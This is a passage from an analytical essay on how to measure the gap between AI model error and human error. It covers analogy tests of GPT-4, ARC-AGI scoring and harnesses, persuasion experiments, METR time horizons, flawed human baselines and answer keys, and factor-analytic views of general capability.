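Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests something other than analogy. They argued that a solver has to count to convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet, and that language models count badly.

Webb and colleagues gave letter-string problems in a shuffled alphabet to about 200 people and to several versions of GPT-4. Without step-by-step reasoning or code, GPT-4 solved 21.7%, far fewer than people. It did better when it reasoned step by step before answering, but still worse than people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. When told not to run code, this version solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions.

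Lewis and Mitchell, who had seen an earlier version of this reply, answered that the problems don't require working out letters' positions in the alphabet, because a solver can continue a sequence by finding which letter comes next in the alphabet on the page. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter in an invented alphabet, it was right every time, and it found the preceding letter at least 97% of the time.

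Each side's evidence fits part of the results. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters up to two places apart only 10.8% of the time. Half their problems involved steps of two places, and bad counting could plausibly explain failures on those. It explains failures on one-place steps less convincingly, since GPT-4 found neighbouring letters easily in Lewis and Mitchell's tests. It also does not explain why GPT-4 failed when the blank moved in the digit matrices, and Webb and colleagues' experiments with code cover only letter strings.

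Even when it could run code, GPT-4 solved only 70 of 120 problems in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply. It gave the intended answer to none of the 20 that required correcting an out-of-place letter, though in 16 of them it followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample, 39% of people's errors also followed a valid alternative rule.

The gap ratio depends more on whether the model may use tools than on who is right about the cause. If people's error was about 42%, the same as GPT-4's with code, then GPT-4's gap ratio on this type of problem was about 1 with code and 1.9 without it. The ratio without code describes what the model can do unaided, but the ratio with code is more relevant to whether an AI system could do a person's job, since an employer would have no reason to stop it from running code.

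### Evidence on newer models

Other studies have since tested more models, with mixed results. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original digit matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and confirmed the 2023 result. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, became less accurate on letter strings the further the alphabet was from the usual one. That study tested no people, so it cannot show whether the gap between the model and people widened. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), describes another new analogy task on which Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, matched people while two other models did not.

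*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) still describes the evidence as conflicting, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell narrowed their paper's title to the kind of model they tested when they published it in a journal as *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025).

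These results don't show how current reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, compare with people on altered analogies. Lewis and Mitchell left such models to later work. GPT-4 improved when it reasoned step by step and improved further with code, so there is some reason to expect a smaller fall from systems that routinely do both. The ratios of about 2 on altered problems are results for GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

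### Memorised items, harder items and narrow ability

A model's score can fall on new material because its ability is narrow, which is what Branwen's premise requires. But it can also fall because the model had memorised the old test or because the new items are harder for everyone. These explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | Model on new items from the old source | People on items from a new source |
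|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Falls | No fall |
| Harder items in the new source | No fall | Fall |
| Narrow ability | No fall | No fall |

Miller and colleagues split the change in a model's loss into three parts: the effect of having adapted to the old test, the effect of the new source, and chance in sampling the new items. Adaptation includes a milder form of memorisation, in which developers keep whichever model happens to score best on a test they use repeatedly.

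The new Wikipedia set controls for adaptation to the old test. XLNet and people both lost 2.7 points on it. Since people had not adapted to the old test, the new questions were probably a little harder, or their reference answers less consistent. From the new Wikipedia set to the Amazon set, XLNet lost another 10.6 points while people lost only 0.3, so almost all of XLNet's second drop comes from the change of source.

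Memorisation showed up where developers had trained models on test items. SQuAD's official test answers are secret, but its development set is public and includes answers. All but three models scored about the same on both sets, and developers had trained those three on the development set.

Secrecy offers less protection for models that learn from the whole web. A researcher can instead write new items after a model's training data ends, or compare models whose data ends before and after the items became public. Webb and colleagues did both in a preprint. Their shuffled alphabet was online before their GPT-4's training data ended, so they wrote a second one. GPT-4 with code did about as well on the second alphabet as on the first. Without code, an older GPT-4 whose training data ended before the first alphabet was published did about as well as the newer one. The good results with code therefore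 probably did not come from memorised answers.

Replacing every digit in the digit matrices with a symbol lowered GPT-4's accuracy by less than two points. The drop should have been large if GPT-4 had relied on memorised grids. Moving the blank lowered its accuracy much more, so its weakness had more to do with the form of the problem than with particular items.

To test whether the new items were harder, Miller and colleagues compared the types of question in each set. They measured a model's score on each type of answer in SQuAD, such as names or numbers, and weighted these scores by how common each type was in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted an average loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14.0. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing malformed questions and wrong answers from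 the Amazon set made almost no difference, so defective answer keys do not explain the fall.

Such checks detect only the kinds of difficulty that someone has thought to measure, which is why the human scores are important. XLNet and people had the same score on the original test, so a general increase in difficulty should have lowered both scores about equally.

Changing the material sometimes lowers people's accuracy as well as models'. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that both reason more accurately when the content of a logic problem agrees with prior knowledge about the world. Someone who retested only the models on unbelievable content might wrongly conclude that the gap between models and people had widened, because people share this weakness.

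Even when people score as well on the changed material as on the original, a model's score may fall because the new format requires a minor skill the model lacks, as Webb and colleagues argued about counting. Supplying that skill, for example by letting the model run code, shows how much of the fall its absence explains. Researchers can test separately for narrow training by training the model on more varied material and checking whether the fall shrinks, as it did for Delphi.

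### How much the choice of material matters

These controls can explain why a score fell on a particular new set, but researchers still choose the set. For GPT-4 on the digit matrices, the gap ratio is 0.70 with one set and 2.3 with another. Researchers who suspect a weakness tend to choose changes that will expose it, which creates the same problem as selecting benchmark items that models get wrong. They could also choose changes that hurt people more. If Miller and colleagues had translated the Amazon reviews into Finnish, most English-speaking readers would have lost nearly all their points, while a multilingual model might have lost some.

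*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) shows how widely a model's error can vary across kinds of text. The benchmark measures perplexity on 546 domains of English text and computer code, including academic fields, Reddit discussion groups and programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues trained six billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text. Before training, they removed any document that contained a paragraph from the test text, except for code, where short lines repeat too often for this to work.

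One of the six, trained on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it. These are losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats per token. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the model did worse than random guessing on the second collection. That collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to format equations, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the web filter had removed this kind of text from the training data. The models trained on more varied sources did not fail this badly on these papers.

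One domain like this can dominate an average. The collection with the failure has seven domains. If the model had a perplexity of 15 on each of the other six, the plain average of the perplexities would be about 56,000. Averaging the losses and then converting to perplexity would give 64.

Paloma has no human scores, so it cannot show how large the gap between models and people is. The model's loss on the first collection of papers would be 0.79 times people's if their perplexity were 28, and 1.36 times people's if it were 7. Magnusson and colleagues rank domains by the median perplexity of their six models, which gives some idea of which texts are hard, but models trained on similar text can share the same weaknesses. People's scores on the LaTeX papers would also depend on how well they knew LaTeX.

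High perplexity also does not necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge of the subject. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long threads from other fringe forums had lower ones, probably because long threads give a model more context. About 5% of the vocabulary accounts for half the total loss, so a domain's score depends heavily on how well the model predicts common words and punctuation. In a preliminary comparison, lower perplexity was associated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others, depending on the source of the text. Measuring perplexity on new kinds of text therefore cannot replace retesting a model on new kinds of task.

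## Tests in many subjects scored against people

If domains are kinds of task, error in a domain is the share of its tasks that a model or a person fails. Many benchmarks have no measured human error rate. The table below covers five tests that have one, all with model results published in 2026.

Three of the tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well people and AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so players have to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. In the other two tests, people and AI models held text conversations with strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades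 expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much these conversations changed the strangers' political opinions or increased their donations to a charity.

The human scores for ARC-AGI-1 come from ARC Prize's technical report for 2024 and are based on only two people. More than 400 people tried ARC-AGI-2. A chart in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) shows how many of them solved each task, and it implies that roughly half of their attempts succeeded in the set ARC Prize uses to test models. The model scores on these two tests are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as reported by the news site The Decoder. For ARC-AGI-3, the human figure comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* and the model scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

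| Test | People tested | Human result | Model result | Date | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people | 97% and 98% | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) | July 2026 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Over 400 untrained people | About 50% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | July 2026 | About 0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 458 members of the public | Finished 42% of attempts at the public games | Scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Scores not comparable |
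| Changing opinions | 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 12.9 points (several models) | June 2026 | No error rate |
| Raising donations | 18 professional canvassers | 6.6 pence out of £1 | 21.3 pence out of £1 (Claude Opus 4.6) | June 2026 | No error rate |

Claude Opus 5 matches the two people on ARC-AGI-1 and makes about a fifth as many errors as the average participant on ARC-AGI-2. The persuasion tests have no gap ratio because error can't be measured without knowing what a perfect persuader would achieve. In those tests, the models changed opinions 1.6 times as much as the debaters did and raised 3.2 times as much money as the canvassers did.

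The models' error is not twice the human error in any of these results. But most of the results would be quite different if the models were compared with other people or given other rules.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that about ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% is therefore the group's combined result, and no single person achieved it.

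In the results the foundation published for the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The private games, which the foundation uses to test models, are harder, so the average person would probably finish fewer than 42% of them.

A rule that at least two of ten players must finish a game also admits some games that most people cannot finish. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will finish it.

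The model's score is not the share of games it finishes. It depends on how many actions the model needs on each level:

level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The total for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

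The baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. A score of 100% therefore means roughly that a model completes every level as efficiently as a typical successful player, a much higher standard than the average participant met.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how much higher it is. Five of the public games had exactly ten attempts each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. If every player had matched the baseline on each level they completed, they would have averaged at most 67% under the scoring rule. Their real average must have been lower unless the fast players made up for the slow ones. GPT-6 Astra's lower score of 62.7% comes from harder games, so it may already be above an average person's.

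In March 2026, the best model had scored 0.50%. Measured against the average participant, the gap on ARC-AGI-3 probably changed sign within six months.

Human error on ARC-AGI-2 is ambiguous in the same way. Its builders kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so they too can say that people solve every task. By that measure human error is zero, and any mistake by a model makes the gap ratio infinite. The average participant, however, had an error rate of 50%, which gives Claude Opus 5 a ratio of 0.2.

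### What the model may remember

Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because it was tested with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit its context.

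OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also improved when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The Decoder put the new score at 38.3%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the official set-up. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons between their models unequal, but he considered this acceptable if the companies report the settings and the cost clearly.

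The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it gives every company's model the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 52% fewer on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 a game ($18,817 for 55 games), while the human participants received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

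A harness can also supply part of the solution. The foundation found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers had developed the harness on a few of the public games. Such scores reflect the researchers' skill as well as the model's, and the foundation keeps them off its official leaderboard.

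The rise in the best ARC-AGI-2 score from 3.0% in May 2025 to 90.4% may partly reflect practice with this type of puzzle. The foundation believes that companies' models have since learned from large numbers of tasks like those in the first two tests, whether or not the companies intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. To reduce the problem in ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones, though a developer could still train a model on other games of the same kind.

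### How the choice of people changes the gap

Hackenburg and colleagues show how much a human baseline can depend on who provides it. In each conversation, a persuader tried to move a stranger towards a position on British policy. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these strangers and a control group who chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

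| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

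The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against AI, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations.

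The AI's effect was 2.7 times as large as that of the random workers and 1.4 times as large as that of the coached debaters, the best human group. The size of its lead therefore depended on which people it was compared with, but the AI was ahead in every comparison, and none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

The lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and reply speed. Elite debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI had the same effect as the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

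The right comparison depends on the question. The unrestricted AI is more relevant to a political campaign deciding whom to employ, but the restricted AI's results suggest that, word for word, the AI argued no better than a coached debater.

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not hold for a conversation with a friend or a face-to-face sale.

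### Time horizons in software, driving and computer use

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because one test may contain harder tasks than another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses human working time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is one hour, even if the model needs only a few minutes.

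For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers collected existing results on nine benchmarks and fitted a curve to them. In simplified notation, the curve is

success rate = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(β × log2(t / h)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and c is the chance of getting the answer right by guessing. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average value on its own software tasks was about 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour would then succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

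If a benchmark gives separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR can determine both the horizon h and β from the data. If it gives only an overall score, METR assumes β is 0.6 and finds the h that would produce that score. METR warns that the second method can produce large errors.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, contest mathematics and science questions. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether a model can operate a computer or a website, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. More than 75% of a sample of failed OSWorld attempts included inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor mouse control may explain part of this difference. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software but were about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

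A fifty-fold difference in horizon does not mean a fifty-fold difference in error. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, with β at 0.6 in both. Suppose also that people fail 28% of the time, as they did on OSWorld. The model's error and its gap ratio then depend on the length of the task:

| Task | Model's error | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 minutes | 3% | 0.1 |
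| Computer use, 2 minutes | 50% | 1.8 |
| Software, 100 minutes | 50% | 1.8 |
| Computer use, 100 minutes | 97% | 3.5 |

On two-minute tasks, this model does far better than people in one domain and worse in the other. On longer tasks, it does worse than people in both. The gap ratio for a whole domain therefore also depends on its mix of short and long tasks.

The horizons are from early 2025 and no longer describe the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as it stood in September 2026, METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

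Some tasks do not fit the method. Models answered questions about long videos almost as accurately as questions about short ones, so METR did not calculate a time horizon for video. On freelance programming jobs, one model's success was not significantly related to what the client paid.

### One person's times, a hundred questions

Many of the human times in METR's comparison are estimates. For MATH, a set of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 questions and got 24 right. The times for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, are based on how long similar problems had taken an author who was preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of demonstrations by 0.72, the share of tasks that people completed, to allow for failed attempts. METR says its estimated trends are fairly sensitive to such choices.

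METR's own software tasks have better human data, because people attempted most of them. But METR describes its horizon as closer to the work of a new hire or outside contractor than to that of someone who knows the project. An experienced employee might finish the same task much faster.

Researchers who study language understanding had raised similar problems earlier. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests on which models had beaten the human baseline in six. They compared the usual way of testing models against people with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov. On SuperGLUE, the human opponents were often online workers, who earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one test.

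On six of the ten tests, the workers answered only 100 questions per test, a small fraction of what the models answered. One of these was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The human score was 89.0% and the best of the five leading models scored 92.4%, for a gap ratio of 0.69. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. The BoolQ scores are therefore not enough to tell whether the model was better than the workers.

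Small samples are an even bigger problem when people make no mistakes. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, people scored 100% and the best model scored 99.4%, so the gap ratio is infinite. But people who answer 100 out of 100 questions correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 3%. If the human rate were 3%, the model would make only a fifth as many errors.

The human scores also combine people's answers in different ways. On BoolQ and COPA, the human score comes from the majority vote of five workers, while on a test of word meanings it is an average of individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Voting therefore cuts human error from 20% to 6%, which more than triples the gap ratio without any change in the model. People share many of their mistakes, so a vote would usually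 help less than this.

These weaknesses don't all favour the model. Low pay and poor instructions lower the human score, but taking a majority vote raises it above what any one person would get. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman language models, but that they could not claim the opposite either.

In the same period, people were clearly ahead on other tests. On MathQA, a set of mathematical questions, they scored 87% and the best systems scored 54.2%, a gap ratio of 3.5. This result is now out of date, since two years later METR found contest mathematics among the domains where models had the longest time horizons.

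*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to document their human baselines. A report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. With these details, a reader can at least tell whether the human score came from specialists with reference materials or from online workers who rushed through the test.

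### Wrong answer keys

Even with a good human baseline, the measured gap can be wrong because the test contains errors. Declerck and colleagues found several defective items in SuperGLUE. In one, a passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. Another question asks what affects the motion of an object, and the answer key accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass", so a reader who judges both answers consistently must get one wrong.

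Suppose a share d of the items has a wrong answer in the key, and that nobody happens to give that answer. Then

measured error = d + (1 − d) × true error

A few defective items have little effect on measured error when true error is high, but they can account for most of it when true error is low. The next table compares two test-takers with true errors of 1% and 4%.

| Share of wrong keys | Gap ratio when the model is better | Gap ratio when the model is worse |
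|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.2 |

Defective test items bring the ratio between model and human error closer to 1, as the entropy floor does in text prediction. A model that makes a quarter as many real mistakes as people can therefore look only slightly better, and its score stops rising before it reaches 100%. If one ARC-AGI-1 task in a hundred were faulty, that would explain two-fifths of the 2.5% of points that Claude Opus 5 missed.

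The formula assumes that neither people nor models can guess the wrong answers in the key, but models sometimes can. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system trained on answers from the same source may learn its accidental patterns and give the expected answer without good evidence, which a person cannot do. Suppose people and a model both have a true error of 2%, and 5% of the keys are wrong. If the model reproduces half of the wrong keys, its measured error is 4.4%, compared with 6.9% for people. The gap ratio would then be 0.64, even though the model and the people are equally accurate.

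In tests of computer use, a program usually checks whether the agent has done the task. *OSReward* (2026) compares such programs with AI judges that watch the agent's run. The best judges agreed with the programs nearly 90% of the time on mobile phones, but much less often on desktop computers. They disagreed partly because the judges tend to accept failed runs as successes. But the programs also make mistakes, so the judges are probably somewhat more accurate than these agreement rates suggest. If a model fails 10% of the tasks on such a benchmark, some of those failures may be checking errors.

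An agent's error rate also depends on whether it gets credit for partly completed tasks. OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the benchmark's leaderboard also gives credit for each checkpoint passed. An agent that passed nine out of ten checkpoints in every task would have an error rate of 100% by the first measure and 10% by the second. To calculate a gap ratio, researchers would need to score people in the same way as the agent.

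### Which tasks become tests

Test builders do not choose tasks at random, and their choices bias the comparison between models and people in different directions. The ARC Prize Foundation wants its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). As with LAMBADA, choosing tasks this way tends to make the gap look larger than it is on other tasks.

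METR expects the opposite bias in most benchmarks: real work in the same field should be harder for models than the benchmark is. Benchmarks have to be cheap to run and easy to score, and developers can train their models on tasks with those properties. This supports Branwen's missing premise for tasks, although METR had no measurements of the size of the difference. METR also suggests that researchers may prefer to build tests in domains where they expect progress soon, which would make gaps seem to close faster than they do across all domains.

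A test may also differ from the work it represents in ways whose effect is uncertain. Epoch AI found the tasks in the original OSWorld generally relevant to real work, and about a third of them involve more than one application. But they all run on Linux with free software such as LibreOffice, while most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize gives this as one reason Astra's near-perfect score does not show that it can handle real-world complexity.

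The largest omissions are whole occupations. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks in its comparison test hardly any of the skills they require. The five tests in the table at the start of this section do not test those skills either, except perhaps for persuasion. If the general gap weighted occupations by the number of people who work in them, a large part of it would depend on tasks that these tests do not score for either people or models.

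## Whether one number can describe the gap

Nursing, management and some other kinds of work have not been tested, so an estimate of the gap that includes them has to rely on results from other domains. Results in programming or mathematics help only if a model's performance in one domain predicts its performance in another. If it does not, a single ratio of model error to human error is an average of unrelated numbers and cannot be used to estimate the gap in untested domains.

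Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. If we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score in one field reduces the typical error in predicting its score in another by about 27%.

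### Factor analysis

Psychologists developed factor analysis to find out whether a few hidden quantities can account for people's scores on many tests. With one hidden quantity, or factor, the model is

score of test-taker i on test j = λ(j) × F(i) + e(i, j)

F(i) is test-taker i's level on the factor. The loading λ(j) measures how strongly test j depends on the factor, and e(i, j) is everything else, including skills that only test j requires. All scores are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. If the remainders e(i, j) are uncorrelated with each other and with F, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the factor explains a share λ(j)² of the variance on test j.

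For example, if three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the correlations between pairs of tests are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The factor explains 81%, 64% and 36% of the variance on the three tests, or 60% on average. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and work out the loadings. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the largest share of the variance.

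### The common factor among language models

In people, a general factor typically explains 40–50% of the variance in test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a stronger one in 591 language models. The correlations between its 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor explained 66% of the variance. But nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the figure.

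The correlation between skills also depends on which models are compared. Suppose that among models released this year, skill at history is unrelated to skill at programming. Adding some models from 2019 that are bad at both would create a strong correlation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, and warns that progress over time inflates such figures.

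When Krakauer split the models by release date, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This might mean that models have become more specialised, but the evidence is weak because the later figure comes from only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a share of around 60%.

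### Text prediction as a separate ability

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

The language-modelling factor depended mainly on tests of next-token prediction, scored in bits per byte. Its correlation with the reasoning factor was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. Larger models tended to be better at both. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, which probably explains part of the weak correlation.

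This result matters for both readings of "all domains", because a model's gap in predicting text may be only weakly related to its gap in doing tasks, even when it is compared only with other models. The result does not refute Branwen's pretraining thesis, since size improved both abilities, but it makes the loss a poor guide to the reasoning of models with further training. The evidence is limited, because 29 models are few for a factor analysis and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

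### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis usually requires every test-taker to have taken every test. Item response theory can compare test-takers who answered different questions, because it estimates the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the test-takers. In the two-parameter version,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

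where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use this formula with a constant multiplying a.

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If the discrimination parameter, a, is 1 for both questions, a test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%.

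The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Suppose one model scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and another scores 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 2, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The two models then have the same estimated ability. The two difficulties can be compared because other models were tested on both benchmarks.

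One number per model predicted the scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues still write that it "is of course not the case" that a single number captures a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of models' benchmark scores. The first component, which gives each model a single score, explained about half the variance. The second, barely distinguishable from chance, separated out models that were good at operating software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this "Claudiness" because most of the models that scored highest on it were Anthropic's. The remaining components looked like noise, but a skill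 that only one benchmark tests would also look like noise. The other half of the variance could therefore include real differences between domains.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common component. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that all rise because developers work on all of them. The separate component for Claude models is slight evidence for the second explanation.

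The two explanations have different implications for Branwen's missing premise. If performance depends on a single ability, progress on benchmarks should carry over to work that nobody tests, but if it depends on separate abilities, the gap may be larger than on benchmarks in domains that developers have no reason to train for.

### Why an ability scale gives no ratio

The index alone cannot show a gap such as "twice the error". Epoch AI chose its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the index's predictions unchanged but raise the ratio between these two models from 1.15 to 1.67. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* makes the related point that METR's time horizon ties ability to an outside quantity, human working time, while the index does not.

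Calculating a gap ratio requires converting abilities back into errors on particular questions, so the ratio depends on how hard those questions are. In the table, the model is assumed to have an ability of 1 and the person an ability of 2, with a equal to 1 for every question.

| Difficulty | Model's error | Person's error | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
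| 2 | 73% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 1.1 |

In every row, the difference in ability is the same and the model's odds of an error are 2.7 times the human's, but the gap ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.1. Even if one ability determined performance in every domain, the gap ratio would be two only at a particular level of difficulty.

### Measurement invariance

A factor that ranks models does not necessarily rank people on the same scale. Correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks cannot show whether people are ahead or behind. If every model scored 20 points lower on one benchmark, those correlations would not change, but the gap between models and people on that benchmark would.

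To place both on one scale, the test must have measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal condition:

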